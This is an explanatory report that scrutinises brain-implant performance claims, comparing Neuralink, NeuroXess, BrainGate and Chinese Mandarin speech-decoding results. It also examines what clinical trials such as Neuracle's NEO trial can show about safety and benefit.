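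### Comparing it with other results

The best-known academic result on a grid is BrainGate's, from 2017. Scientific American describes the test as a 6 by 6 grid with squares lighting up at random. The group had reported comparable typing results in 2015 using software that predicted the next letter from the statistics of English, but it used no such software in the 2017 study. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives the three participants' scores as 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4. BrainGate lists the best score alongside a typing speed of 39 correct characters, or about eight words, a minute.

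| Result | Reported | Bits per second | Grid | Whose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | February 2017 | 3.7 | 6 by 6 | Best of three people |
| Neuralink | March 2024 | 4.61 | Webgrid | Its first patient |
| Neuralink | July 2024 | 9.51 | Webgrid | The same patient, 133 days after surgery |
| NeuroXess | December 2025 | 5.2 | Not published | The first Triple-F patient |
| Neuralink | October 2026 | 11.32 | Not stated in news reports | Best of more than 20 people |

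Neuralink announced a record score of 4.61 for its patient Noland Arbaugh, about a quarter higher than BrainGate's best. But on Webgrid, a score of 4.61 takes only 27 or 28 net selections a minute, while the BrainGate participant made about 43 on larger squares. By July 2024 Arbaugh had reached 9.51, or about 56 selections a minute on the larger Webgrid. That was clearly better than the BrainGate result, because he was selecting smaller squares and more of them each minute.

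A participant known as P15 holds Neuralink's latest record, 11.32 bits per second, or about 66 selections a minute on the 35 by 35 grid. Łysoń reports that six participants set personal bests and that three of them passed the company's previous record of 10.39. Neuralink says 11.32 is better than most able-bodied people can manage, but a former employee scored 17.1 on the same grid, or 100 net selections a minute, presumably with an ordinary mouse.

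A grid score from Neuralink's "teleporting" mode would be hard to compare with a score from steering the cursor, because the software would select a square instead of following a path. SecurityLab describes the teleporting cursor separately from the record and warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting.

The Financial Times comparison, which Tom's Hardware repeated in February 2026, gave figures of about 10 for Neuralink and 5.2 for NeuroXess. Neuralink's figure is close to its old record, so the comparison was between the two companies' best results. But Neuralink had far more patients to choose from: Tesla North counted 21 in January 2026, while NeuroXess's figure came from one man.

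That difference could account for much of the gap. If, hypothetically, Neuralink users averaged 7 bits per second with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of 21 users would typically score almost 10. Reports of the October record give no average, so a typical Neuralink user's speed is unknown. Only three participants are known to have beaten 10.39 bits per second.

Differences between users can be large. Hahn et al. compared how well the movement signal stood out from the noise in 14 BrainGate electrode arrays. Eleven gave useful movement signals throughout the study, but only three came near the level the researchers measured for able-bodied people using a mouse. The signal improved only logarithmically with the number of electrodes, so going from 100 to 200 helps about as much as going from 200 to 400. An implant with four times as many channels should not be expected to be four times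 as fast.

Neuralink is probably still well ahead in cursor speed. Its record is more than twice NeuroXess's, and its participant Nick passed 10 in his first week. NeuroXess compares better when the two companies' first patients are measured at a similar stage. Arbaugh's announced record was 4.61 about two months after his surgery, and the Triple-F patient's was 5.2 after six weeks. That is a good start for electrodes that do not enter the brain, as long as the unpublished grid was not an easy one.

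### Faster numbers that measure something else

Other results are harder to compare with either company's. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a 2026 study in which a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 110 characters a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. The participant attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard, and an AI model predicted the letters. If each character were a free choice among 26 letters and a space, the grid formula would give about 8.6 bits per second before any penalty for errors. But English is predictable, so the model can correct some letters misread from the brain signal, which it could not do on a grid that lights up at random. The study's other participant, who had ALS, typed more slowly.

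Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second on SONIC, the company's own benchmark. On a 35 by 35 grid, that rate would require almost 20 correct selections every second, which nobody could make. The figure measures how much information the device can carry, and a person choosing targets will use only a small part of that capacity.

Engineers also use bits per second to measure raw data. According to ElonX, Neuralink's implant collects about 200 million bits per second from its electrodes and can send about one million to a phone or computer. A user who scores 10 on Webgrid gets ten bits of useful choice per second from up to a million bits of transmitted data. Comparing one company's data rate with another's grid score would therefore be meaningless.

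### Which Neuralink mark did the patient match?

In the article that the Shanghai Municipal Government republished, Xinhua did not say which Neuralink benchmark the Triple-F patient had matched by day 17. It was most likely Arbaugh's 4.61 from March 2024.

Mao gave the patient's speed as 5.2 in mid-December, several weeks after day 17. If the patient had already matched Arbaugh's 9.51, NeuroXess would surely have announced that instead. Of Neuralink's well-known records, only the 4.61 is low enough for the patient to have matched. If Xinhua meant that record, its statement is true, but the record was about 20 months old and Neuralink had since more than doubled it. Mao also told Qian that 5.2 was considered among the world's best, which is generous. It beats the 2017 academic scores in bits, but it was only a little over half of Neuralink's published best at the time.

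### 96.1 and 91.2 per cent

NeuroXess later published decoding accuracy figures for two men with tetraplegia. Nexithon Technologies cites them from a company release about the regulator's special review. A 28-year-old in Shanghai, injured at the third vertebra of the neck, had 96.1 per cent accuracy after more than six months. A 26-year-old in Nanchang, injured at the fourth, had 91.2 per cent after four months.

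The figures would mean more if NeuroXess had said what the decoder had to get right. It could have been choosing between "open" and "close", or among ten different finger movements. If all choices are equally likely and errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, the information in each choice is:

log₂K + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (K − 1)]

K is the number of choices and P is the accuracy. With two choices, 96.1 per cent accuracy gives about 0.76 bits. With ten choices, 91.2 per cent accuracy gives about 2.6 bits, more than three times as much, so the decoder with the lower percentage could easily be the better one.

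Chance can greatly inflate accuracy when there are few choices, since guessing between two is right half the time. The problem is worse if one answer is much more common than the others. If the patient rests for 95 per cent of the recording and the company scores every time step, a useless decoder that always outputs "rest" will be 95 per cent accurate.

Software can also trade speed for accuracy. If a decoder is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated, taking a majority vote over five attempts raises its accuracy to about 94 per cent, but the patient waits five times as long. The grid score would reflect that delay, unlike an accuracy percentage alone.

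The gap between the two men's results is also weak evidence of a real difference. If each figure came from 100 attempts, a gap of about five percentage points could easily be due to chance. NeuroXess may have used many more attempts, but the reported figures don't include the number.

### Under 50 milliseconds

NeuroXess reports a delay of less than 50 milliseconds but has not made clear when the measurement starts and ends. Nexithon Technologies calls it decoding delay and reports it for one patient's tasks at SimLife. Jiemian's *NeuroXess completes remote chess test using brain-computer interface* reports the same limit for the chess game between two patients, but calls it "end-to-end". Both articles rely on information from the company.

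A decoding delay might cover only the computer's calculation. An end-to-end delay should run from the brain activity to the result the patient sees, including radio transmission, the network and the device that moves. Light in an optical fibre needs only about 4 milliseconds each way to cover 800 kilometres, so the distance does not rule out a total delay below 50 milliseconds. But a powered glove is unlikely to finish moving a finger in that time, so the measurement probably ended when the glove or the screen received the command.

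Even with a true delay of 50 milliseconds, the implant may respond slowly, because the decoder's smoothing can spread a change of direction over half a second. A company can also report a shorter delay by starting the measurement after it has collected the signal, or by quoting the typical delay and leaving out the occasional long ones, which would matter to a wheelchair user.

### 84 per cent of trips

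The figure for Mr Song's trips at SimLife is a more practical measure because it counts whole journeys from his flat to the shop. The figure comes from the company and covers one patient.

Completing a whole trip is harder than getting a single command right. If a trip takes 20 commands and each must be correct, a decoder with 96.1 per cent accuracy would complete only about 45 per cent of trips. Completing 84 per cent would require more than 99 per cent accuracy on each command. Mr Song more likely corrected some mistakes on the way, or the software prevented them.

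The AI could have contributed a lot. A wheelchair that detects walls and recognises a gate can steer through it after one command, and shop software can offer a short list of likely items. NeuroXess could separate the AI's contribution from the implant's by running the same trips with the assistance off, and with the assistance on but the brain signal disconnected. If the chair still reached the shop on 60 per cent of trips without Mr Song's signal, the 84 per cent would be much less impressive.

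The reports also omit the number of trips. If there were 25, 84 per cent would mean 21 successes, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 94 per cent. Several hundred trips would give a much more precise estimate. A practised route is easier than an unfamiliar one, so a trip to a shop he had never visited would better test everyday use.

### Chess over 800 kilometres

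According to Nexithon Technologies, the June 2026 match was a game of Chinese chess between the two men whose accuracy figures were 96.1 and 91.2 per cent. It was a single demonstration and produced no score for the implant. Jiemian reports that the company said the men made no physical movements.

Chinese chess is an undemanding test of an implant's speed. The board has 90 points, so a player who picks a piece and then its destination needs about 13 bits per move. At 5.2 bits per second, that takes two and a half seconds, and most players spend longer than that deciding on a move. Software that offers only legal moves would make the task easier still, because even a decoder that chose at random would produce a legal game. Better measures would be the share of moves that matched the player's intention, the time each move took and the number he had to undo.

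Two people with the same type of implant could use their implants at the same time in different cities, one of them well over six months after surgery. That result is more interesting than the 800-kilometre distance, which mostly tests the internet connection.

The 28-year-old is probably also the man who scored 5.2, so all of NeuroXess's headline figures for movement come from two or three people. Many of the company's 65 trial cases involved earlier devices or other conditions, so their results might not be comparable. But without those results, nobody outside the company can tell whether these two or three people are typical.

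### Questions for the next claim

Huxiu's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) asked of a recent Neuralink speech result whether it was a peak or an average, and whether the company had set the test content in advance. Those questions work just as well for cursors and wheelchairs, and a few others are worth adding:

1. What did the user have to do, and how many possible answers were there?
2. Is the figure the best run, the average or the total, and how many attempts did the company count?
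3. How many people took the test, and what did the others score?
4. Had the user practised this exact task?
5. How much could the software do with the brain signal disconnected?
6. How long after surgery was the test, and how much calibration did the user need that day?

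## Decoding spoken Mandarin

NeuroXess announced in January 2025 that it had decoded Mandarin speech from a patient's brain in real time. The patient was reading aloud, although Xinhua reported that the device had decoded her thoughts. The result is therefore much less impressive for people who cannot speak, but it is still useful evidence about decoding a difficult language.

### Few syllables, many characters

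A Mandarin syllable has up to three parts. The initial is the opening consonant, the final is the rest of the sound, and the tone is how the pitch moves. In *fáng*, which can mean "house", the initial is *f*, the final is *ang* and the accent marks a rising tone. The same initial and final with a falling tone, *fàng*, can mean "to put".

Mandarin has about 418 syllables without tones and 1,298 with them, according to *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Those syllables represent about 13,000 characters, about 3,500 of them common. The syllable *jiā* can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good".

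This makes errors hard to repair. If a decoder gets one sound wrong in "elephant", the result is not an English word, and software can easily guess the right one. One wrong sound in a Mandarin syllable often produces another real syllable with its own set of characters. But the small number of syllables also helps, because a computer can learn to recognise each one directly. Zhou Zhitao, a co-author of the paper, told the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) that about 400 syllables and four tones are enough to build the characters people need every day.

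### From brain signals to a sentence

Most speech decoders rely on the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. They estimate the speech movements a person is attempting, much as a cursor decoder estimates attempted hand movements.

Suppose a patient wants to say 房间很暖和, "the room is warm". Without tones, the syllables are *fang jian hen nuan huo*. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception*, use this sentence to illustrate their method. One network estimates the initial of each syllable and another estimates the final. For the first syllable, with invented numbers, they might produce:

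| Initial | Probability | Final | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.6 | ang | 0.5 |
| t | 0.3 | ian | 0.4 |

Multiplying these gives 0.30 for *fang*, 0.24 for *fian*, 0.15 for *tang* and 0.12 for *tian*. Mandarin has no syllable *fian*, so the software drops it. It then does the same for the other four syllables and keeps the most probable sequences (20 in Yuan and colleagues' system).

A language model then turns the syllables into characters, using its knowledge of which sentences people are likely to say. A simple way to combine the two kinds of evidence is:

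score = probability from the brain signals × probability of the sentence

*Tian jian hen nuan huo* is also a valid sentence, 田间很暖和, meaning "it's warm in the fields". The brain signals favour *fang* over *tian* by 2.5 to 1. If the language model assigns a warm room four times the probability of warm fields, the combined odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the room.

The language model can also override a correct reading of the brain signals. If the patient meant the fields and the signals favoured *tian* by 2.5 to 1, the system would still choose the room, by 4 to 2.5. Because the sentence on the screen would be fluent, nobody but the patient would notice the error.

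A tone decoder adds a third probability to multiply with the other two. It could distinguish *fáng jiān*, "room", from *fàng jiàn*, "to shoot arrows", though the words "is warm" would already distinguish them, but it could not distinguish "room" from "fields", because both have the same tones.

Yuan and colleagues left tones out of their decoder. They worked with 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in the brain, and their network correctly identified which of four tones a spoken syllable had only 58 per cent of the time. Without tones, the 20 best sequences included a perfect one for about 28 per cent of spoken sentences. With tones, this fell to about 8 per cent, partly because a perfect sequence now had to have the right tones as well. The software got about 15 per cent of characters wrong in the best participant's spoken sentences. It can't show any of a sentence until it has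 the whole sentence, which would be awkward in conversation.

### What NeuroXess's patient did

NeuroXess's patient was a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy at Huashan Hospital. Pandaily's *Mandarin Chinese Decoded from Brain Signals* reports that a tumour affecting her language area caused the seizures. Her doctors placed a 256-channel array on her brain to find where the seizures began and removed it after 13 days. Qian and colleagues do not date the operation, but the details match the December 2024 trial NeuroXess announced.

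The contacts were 3 millimetres apart, much further apart than in the array Liu describes. In an even grid, they would cover about 23 square centimetres, enough to reach brain areas involved in hearing as well as those that move the mouth.

She read single characters aloud, one for each of 394 syllables, and produced about nine hours of recordings over 11 days. Speech-recognition software checked her pronunciation, and each character turned green when she said it correctly. She read every syllable at least 30 times. The decoder's accuracy rose from 20 per cent with five readings of each syllable to 56 per cent with 20 readings.

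Xinhua reported 71 per cent accuracy on 142 common syllables within five days of the operation. Sun (2025), in *China Makes Breakthrough in BCI*, adds that the team covered all 418 syllables within seven days. The later paper reports 71.2 per cent accuracy on 394 syllables, after the researchers dropped some that the patient did not know well. Random guessing would be right about once in 400 attempts, so this is a strong result. But the team calculated the accuracy afterwards from recordings, not while the patient was using the system.

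The decoder also identified 69.1 per cent of tones, although the array did not fully cover the area that controls the larynx. This figure may overstate how well the decoder detected tone, because the woman read only one character for each syllable, so each syllable normally came with only one tone. A network that recognised the syllable could have learned its usual tone without detecting any change in pitch.

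The live test was much smaller. On the last day of recording, she read the same five sentences in six rounds. The decoder got 61.5 per cent of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1 per cent with a language model. Those percentages are consistent with the system typically getting 16 of 26 characters right without the language model and 19 with it. The researchers had trained the language model on the sentences used in the experiment, so the test can't show how well the system would handle new sentences.

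The system also needed her to speak aloud, because it used a microphone to detect when each syllable began. The team had run out of time to set up detection from brain signals. The researchers later built a detector that uses only brain signals, and they report that it also worked when a patient articulated silently, with a delay of about a fifth of a second.

The researchers calculated the reported speed of 49.7 characters a minute from the system's processing time, and it is faster than the roughly 30 she averaged when reading single characters. It is therefore probably the rate the software could handle, not the rate at which she communicated. Even if she did communicate at that speed, it would only match the fastest existing communication aids, which 人民網日本語版's *中国初の中国語の2標的型BMIの臨床試験に成功* (2026) puts at about 50 characters a minute.

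Xinhua reported NeuroXess's figure for decoding delay as less than 100 milliseconds per character, and Pandaily later reported it as 65 milliseconds per syllable. But the decoder uses one second of signal, ending 0.7 seconds after the syllable starts, so these figures can cover only the computing done after that signal is recorded.

She also used speech to control a robotic hand. The decoder got 78.3 per cent of the characters right, but only 54 per cent of the commands, because a command worked only if every character was correct.

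### Aloud, silently or in the imagination

Sun describes the patient as "unable to move or speak", which cannot be right if she read aloud for nine hours. Speaking aloud gives the decoder more brain activity to work with, because moving the mouth normally and hearing the result both produce it. Engineers can also use the audio to tell exactly what the person said and when.

A person with ALS may still try to speak, aloud or silently, even if the muscles barely respond. The motor cortex still sends commands, so a decoder like NeuroXess's could work, but engineers would have to train it without a clear recording of the voice. Purely imagined speech is much harder to decode. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of 13 people in which decoders made two-way choices about imagined words. Even the results that were better than chance were typically only 60 per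 cent accurate, when guessing would give 50.

NeuroXess has shown that a surface array can pick up enough information to tell hundreds of spoken Mandarin syllables apart, but not that someone who cannot speak can use the system to talk.

### Ten patients and 54 characters

Another Shanghai team tried to shorten the training. *Breakthrough in brain-computer interface gives voice to the voiceless* (2025), on the Shanghai government's website, describes a study by the Shanghai Yansi Institute of Brain-like Artificial Intelligence and Huashan Hospital. Ten epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes read 54 characters aloud for about 100 minutes. The system could then decode 1,951 common characters.

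This works because the decoder learns initials and finals separately. If it has learned *f* from one character and *ang* from another, it can recognise *fang* without a recording of it. The figure of 1,951 therefore seems to be the number of characters the decoder can spell from the parts it has learned, and the patients may not have tested them all.

The reported accuracy was over 83 per cent for initials and 84 per cent for finals. If the errors are independent, both parts of a syllable are right about 70 per cent of the time. All five syllables of the Mandarin for "the room is warm" would then be right only about one time in six, so the language model has many errors to correct.

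Those figures may also come from the better participants. Yuan and colleagues later decoded spoken characters with an average accuracy of 60 per cent for initials and 50 per cent for finals, while their best results were 85 and 80 per cent. Their team seems to include Li Meng, the Yansi Institute's chief scientist.

China Daily reported that the ten patients communicated "through their thoughts alone". Like NeuroXess's patient, they had trained the system by reading aloud.

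### Patients who were losing their speech

In March 2025, a 67-year-old woman with ALS who could not speak used NeuCyber's Beinao-1 implant to produce the sentence "I want to eat" on a screen (Lu Stout and He, 2025, *China is catching up to the US in brain tech*). The project's chief scientist, Luo Minmin, said she could produce simple sentences "quite accurately". Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) gives the Beinao-1 team's accuracy figure as 52 per cent on a limited set of words. That is too low for easy conversation, but notable for electrodes outside the dura.

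Huashan, Fudan University, StairMed and other partners reported a much stronger result in November 2026. Their patient was a 53-year-old former nursery teacher with ALS, identified only as Li, whose speech had deteriorated until her husband could understand only about a fifth of it. In September, surgeons gave her two of StairMed's 256-channel implants, one in an area that controls articulation and one in an area that carries information about tone.

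After more than a month of training, the system decoded over 95 per cent of characters when she tried to speak aloud, at about 80 a minute. When she spoke silently, it decoded over 90 per cent at about 110 a minute. 人民網日本語版 describes the silent condition as thinking of the words without voicing them, but Inside BCI reports that she moves her lips, so she was probably mouthing the words at least some of the time.

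The team has not published a paper on Li. In principle, her test allowed any Chinese character, which is far more demanding than five fixed sentences. But in free expression only Li knows what she meant to say, and the reports do not describe how the researchers checked the output against it. They used a large language model to help choose the characters, so the output could be fluent without matching what she meant.

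Several of the researchers had also worked on the NeuroXess study. They used a rival company's penetrating electrodes for their first ALS patient. The state supported this work too, through the national brain-science programme and a Shanghai laboratory for BCI trials, according to Xinhua.

### Compared with English

The best English system has been in use for far longer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, evidently the home user called Casey, who has 256 penetrating electrodes. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated nearly two million words.

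| Implant | User | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Speed per minute | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroXess | Epilepsy, reading aloud | Five fixed sentences | 73.1% of characters | 49.7 characters | 13 days |
| Beinao-1 | ALS | Limited set of words | 52% | Not reported | Not reported |
| StairMed | ALS, speaking silently | Any character, in principle | Over 90% of characters | About 110 characters | Under three months when announced |
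| BrainGate (English) | ALS, speaking silently | 125,000 words | 96.5% of words | 49.7 words | Nearly two years |

Casey was over 99 per cent accurate when he tried to voice the words, but he managed only about 31 words a minute. Like Li, he was faster and less accurate when he spoke silently. A Chinese word averages about one and a half characters, so Li's 110 characters might be roughly 70 words, which makes her speed at least comparable with his. Her accuracy compares less well with his than it appears to, because a two-character word is wrong if either character is wrong.

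Even Casey's results are less clear-cut at home, where he rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely correct when they first appeared and corrected another 13 per cent himself. Most of the rest were largely correct.

Researchers decoding English speech are now working on pitch as well. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system at the University of California, Davis that turns brain signals directly into a voice, with a 10-millisecond delay. A 58-year-old former singer with ALS used an implant to sing a scale. Control of pitch makes a voice more expressive in English, and in Mandarin it could help distinguish words.

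### What a permanent speech implant would need

NeuroXess said in May 2026 that another epilepsy patient had reached 300 characters a minute, according to Inside BCI, but it has not published that result. Ordinary speech is usually above 150 characters a minute. A faster result from someone who can talk would not show that the decoder works for a person with little or no voice. The company's main remaining task is to show that such a person can train it by attempting sentences on a screen, and then use it to say new ones.

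The hardware would also have to change. In early 2025, Sixth Tone reported that NeuroXess's patients wore headgear and had to stay connected to power and data cables. The Triple-F system removes those cables, but the company's published speech results do not come from it. If the Triple-F array is as small as the one Liu describes, it would cover less than a fifth of the area covered in the speech study. Surgeons might then need a larger film or a second one to record both articulation and tone.

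*Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* argues that surface electrodes should in theory give steadier speech signals over time, but Casey's penetrating electrodes have already worked for nearly two years. He still has a cable through his skin, and his carers need about 20 minutes each day to set up the equipment.

Zhou told the People's Daily that nearly 8 million people in China have lost the ability to use language because of brain disease. Many of them could not use this kind of decoder. Qian and colleagues note that the decoder suits people whose speech motor areas are intact, such as many people with ALS. Someone who has trouble finding words after a stroke may not form a clear sentence for the motor cortex to send.

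NeuroXess's registered trial concerns hand movement, so it will not settle these questions about decoding speech. StairMed has registered a study of its Mandarin speech implant and plans to enrol four people and follow each for a year.

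## Testing safety and benefit in clinical trials

NeuroXess's announced movement results come from two or three people. To sell its implant, the company has to show that the device is safe and useful for a wider group of patients. Chinese developers do this in stages, each with more patients and stricter rules than the last. Neuracle is the only one to have taken a BCI implant through every stage, so its NEO trial is the best guide to what NeuroXess has to do and how much such a trial can prove.

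### From a borrowed operation to a registered trial

The earliest human tests usually involve people who need brain surgery anyway. A surgeon removing a tumour may lay a new array on the exposed brain for a few minutes. Doctors looking for the source of epileptic seizures may leave one in place for a week or two, as they did with NeuroXess's Mandarin speech patient. Engineers learn whether the array records well and their decoder works, with little extra risk to the patient. But the array comes out too soon to show how the brain reacts to it over a year. Most of these patients can move and speak, so the test can't show whether a paralysed person would benefit.

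In an investigator-initiated study, doctors give the implant to the people it is meant for and leave it in. These studies typically enrol one to five people, according to *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026). The first Triple-F operation was at this stage. A study this small can show that a system works in at least one person and can expose a fault that affects nearly everyone, but it can't show how often the system works, because doctors tend to pick patients they expect to do well and can adjust the decoder or the training as they go.

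A registered trial follows a plan that sets out in advance who can take part and what the doctors will measure. Several hospitals use the same version of the device and follow Good Clinical Practice (GCP), a set of rules on consent, record-keeping and inspection. But a trial of a few dozen people over a few months is too small to reveal rare harms and too short to show whether an implant lasts ten years.

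"Registered" can have two meanings for a trial. In the Chinese phrase it refers to registering a product for sale, but researchers can also register a study by entering it in a public database, whether or not anyone plans to sell a product. Chen and colleagues count 134 BCI trials registered in this second sense in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, and many of them will never support an application to sell a product.

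The American equivalents are the early feasibility study and the pivotal study. Synchron's COMMAND study, a typical early feasibility study, followed six people for a year and looked mainly for serious harm from the device, such as death or a permanent increase in disability. Clinical Trials Arena reports that there was none. A pivotal study tests the design a company wants to sell, in enough people to support the company's application for approval.

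The two countries differ most in how an early study gets permission to start. In the United States, the FDA decides. It turned down Neuralink's first request in 2022 and agreed the following year, according to Scientific American. In October 2026, Paradromics needed the FDA's approval just to recruit people who lived more than four hours' drive from a study hospital. In China, approval from a hospital's own ethics committee can be enough. Huxiu's *脑机接口临床试验，在全国抢病人* (2026) describes a spinal injury study that Shandong Provincial Hospital set up with StairMed. The hospital's committee approved it on 28 July 2026, and recruitment opened nationwide the same day. This probably saves Chinese companies months, but it means fewer outsiders check the plan before surgeons operate on the first patients.

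### The NEO trial

Neuracle's feasibility stage involved four people. Surgeons at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing operated on the first, a man in his 50s, in October 2023. The first NEO operation at Huashan followed in late 2024, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *First brain-computer implant in Shanghai opens new medical frontiers* (2024). The registered trial, led jointly by Huashan and Xuanwu, began in May 2025. Qian (2025) reports in *China Kicks Off Human Testing of Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices* that it was enrolling by the start of June. By 4 December, when the hospitals met to discuss the results, 32 people had the implant.

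According to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy*, participants had to be between 18 and 65, with tetraplegia from a neck injury. They had to have been diagnosed at least a year earlier and been stable for six months. They also had to be almost unable to grasp a ball or pour water, but able to bring a hand to the mouth. NEO's air-powered glove closes the hand, but the patient has to move the hand to the cup. The trial excluded people who needed a ventilator, had severe spasms or took blood-thinning drugs. The first Triple-F patient, who cannot move below the shoulders, would probably not have qualified.

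Everyone in the trial received a working implant and knew it, and there was no control group. Chen and colleagues report that 11 hospitals took part, while Fudan University says Huashan worked with 11 others. The registry copy lists only two sites and still describes the trial as "not yet enrolling", so Neuracle has apparently not kept the entry up to date.

Pandaily's *100% Success Rate* (2025) reports that all 32 patients could grasp objects at home with the glove and met the trial's main endpoint. It does not define that endpoint, which matters because a small improvement might have been enough to meet it.

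The scores from the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) are more informative. In this test, an examiner rates 19 arm and hand tasks from 0 to 3. The patients' scores on the six grasping tasks rose by an average of 8 to 9 points out of 18, or about 1.4 points per task. A patient who could not lift a block before might now lift it slowly or awkwardly, which is a real gain for someone who could not hold a cup.

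The patients had lived with the implant for a combined 4,951 days, an average of about five months each. The 32 people in the registered trial cannot have been followed for 18 months, the figure Paradromics gives for all 36 patients, because even the first of them received the implant only about ten months before China approved it in March 2026. Eighteen months would fit the first feasibility patients.

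### Glove, training or recovery?

NEO patients get an implant, a powered glove and months of training. The lack of a control group is not a serious problem for assessing grasping with the system switched on, because each patient can also be tested without it. Six months after his operation, the first patient tried to move objects from the centre of a three-by-three grid to the squares around it. With the system, he succeeded every time within ten seconds, compared with 35 per cent of the time without it.

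The glove supplied the force, however, so the test shows only that an implant and a glove together work better than a bare hand. It does not show that the implant works better than a cheaper way of controlling the same glove, such as a voice command or a switch at the shoulder. People in the trial could move their arms, so many could probably have used a switch.

The implant seems to work much better than a cap of scalp electrodes. The researchers tried to detect the first patient's grasps with each and scored the results from 0 to 1, with missed grasps and false alarms lowering the score. The scalp recordings scored 0.16 and the implant scored 0.90.

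The patients' improvement with the device off is harder to explain. Pandaily reports that they gained an average of 10.71 points in total upper-limb function without it. This is more than the 8 to 9 points gained with the glove on, but it probably refers to the full ARAT, which has a maximum of 57 points, compared with 18 for the grasping tasks alone. If half of the 10.71 points came from grasping, they would equal more than 60 per cent of the gain with the glove. Much of the improvement would then come from better function in the patients' own hands. The published averages don't show how many of the points came from grasping.

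Mao Ying of Huashan, who led the trial, thinks the implant and intensive training help form new neural circuits. When the patient tries to grasp, the glove closes the hand, and the sensation travels back towards the brain. Repeating this might strengthen nerve fibres that survived the injury. This is plausible, but intensive training alone might achieve much the same. Fudan University describes a patient called Dong who trained for at least six hours a day and eventually wrote his name without the device. Few people get nearly that much therapy years after an injury. Dong had his operation in November 2024, so he was a feasibility patient, not one of the 32. Fudan also says he wrote his name two years after surgery, although its article appeared only 16 months after the operation.

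Over nine months, the first patient gained 16 ARAT points in his right hand, on which he wore the glove, and 11 in his left. Some of the benefit may have spread from one side to the other, but general exercise and practice at the test are simpler explanations. If the left hand's gain is roughly what the right would have gained without the glove, the glove training accounts for about 5 of the 16 points. One patient's results can't settle how much the training helps, but they are a reason for caution.

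Natural recovery is the least likely explanation for the improvement, because most of it happens in the first year after an injury. According to Fudan's Chinese-language account (复旦大学), the 32 patients had been on a plateau for three to four years. The scoring may have contributed a little, because the examiners knew that every patient had an implant and the ARAT depends partly on their judgement.

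People with old injuries can also improve without brain surgery. Clinical Trials Arena describes Up-LIFT, a trial of an Onward Medical device that stimulates the spinal cord through the skin. The trial enrolled 65 people with long-standing tetraplegia, and 72 per cent of the 60 analysed responded after an average of 25 sessions. The participants first did two months of ordinary rehabilitation so the researchers could see what training achieved alone.

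Neuracle could have done something similar by having patients train with a switch-operated glove before surgery. After surgery, it could have compared weeks when the glove followed the patient's brain signals with weeks when it closed at random. Neither test would have required sham brain surgery.

### How much safety can 32 people show?

Pandaily reports no device-related adverse events and no device defects. To see how reassuring this is, suppose a complication affects a fraction p of patients. The chance that a trial of n people will include no cases is:

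(1 − p)ⁿ

If 3 per cent of patients get an infection, there is a 38 per cent chance that nobody in a trial of 32 people will get one. A complication would have to affect at least about 9 per cent of patients to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of that size. In a study of six people, like Synchron's, it would have to affect at least 39 per cent.

Slow failures are even easier to miss. The 4,951 days add up to less than 14 years of use, so a fault that occurs on average once in 20 years would have about an even chance of not appearing. Neuracle has put the titanium casing through an accelerated ageing test that simulates more than 20 years in the body, but the test can't show how the tissue around the electrodes will change.

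Deciding whether an event is "device-related" also takes judgement. Doctors might blame a wound infection on the operation, in which case it would not count against the device. Tu recommends that independent reviewers decide what caused each event, and that registries continue to follow patients afterwards.

### NeuroXess's trial

NeuroXess's registered trial, led by Mao's team, began on 7 July 2026 in people with tetraplegia from a neck injury. *国内首款硬膜下植入式脑机接口产品启动注册临床试验* (IT之家, 2026) gives the device's formal name as an implantable BCI system for "compensating" hand movement, almost the same as NEO's. Compensation means the system does some of the hand's work, so NeuroXess should not have to prove that the hand itself recovers. The trial's outcome also will not depend on the company's cursor speeds or its Mandarin decoder.

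The reported number of hospitals in the trial ranges from 15 to nearly 20. NeuroXess's announcements do not give the planned number of patients, the main endpoint or an end date. Chen and colleagues searched the Chinese registry a week before the trial started and found no trial of any surface implant. They missed the trial of NEO, which Neuracle had entered in the American database, so a Chinese company's trial can be public without appearing in the Chinese registry.

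NeuroXess's trial is likely to be about as large as NEO's, which had 32 patients, and the one NeuCyber plans for Beinao-1, which would have 36. Each of NeuroXess's hospitals would then treat only about two people. That would be a useful test of the company's claim that hundreds of Chinese hospitals could perform the operation safely, but it would give each team little practice.

Neuracle went from the start of its registered trial to approval in about ten months. NeuroXess will probably take longer. The regulator may want longer follow-up for its Triple-F, which has a battery in the chest, a lead through the neck and electrodes under the dura, none of which Neuracle's NEO has. At Neuracle's pace, NeuroXess would have approval by May 2027, well before its target of wide medical use by late 2028.

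Mao also helped lead the NEO trial, and Fudan University reports that his hospital worked with nearly ten BCI companies in a single year. Few surgeons have seen so many different implants. But he has announced or praised both companies' results, which makes independent review of the data more important.

### Where the rivals stand

| Implant | Stage | People implanted | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
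| NEO | Registered trial finished | 36, in both stages | December 2025 |
| NeuroXess Triple-F | Registered trial | Two or three known from reports | November 2026 |
| Beinao-1 | Registered trial | Nearly 30 in the earlier study | June 2026 |
| StairMed | Investigator-initiated studies, at least until mid-2026 | 42 | November 2026 |
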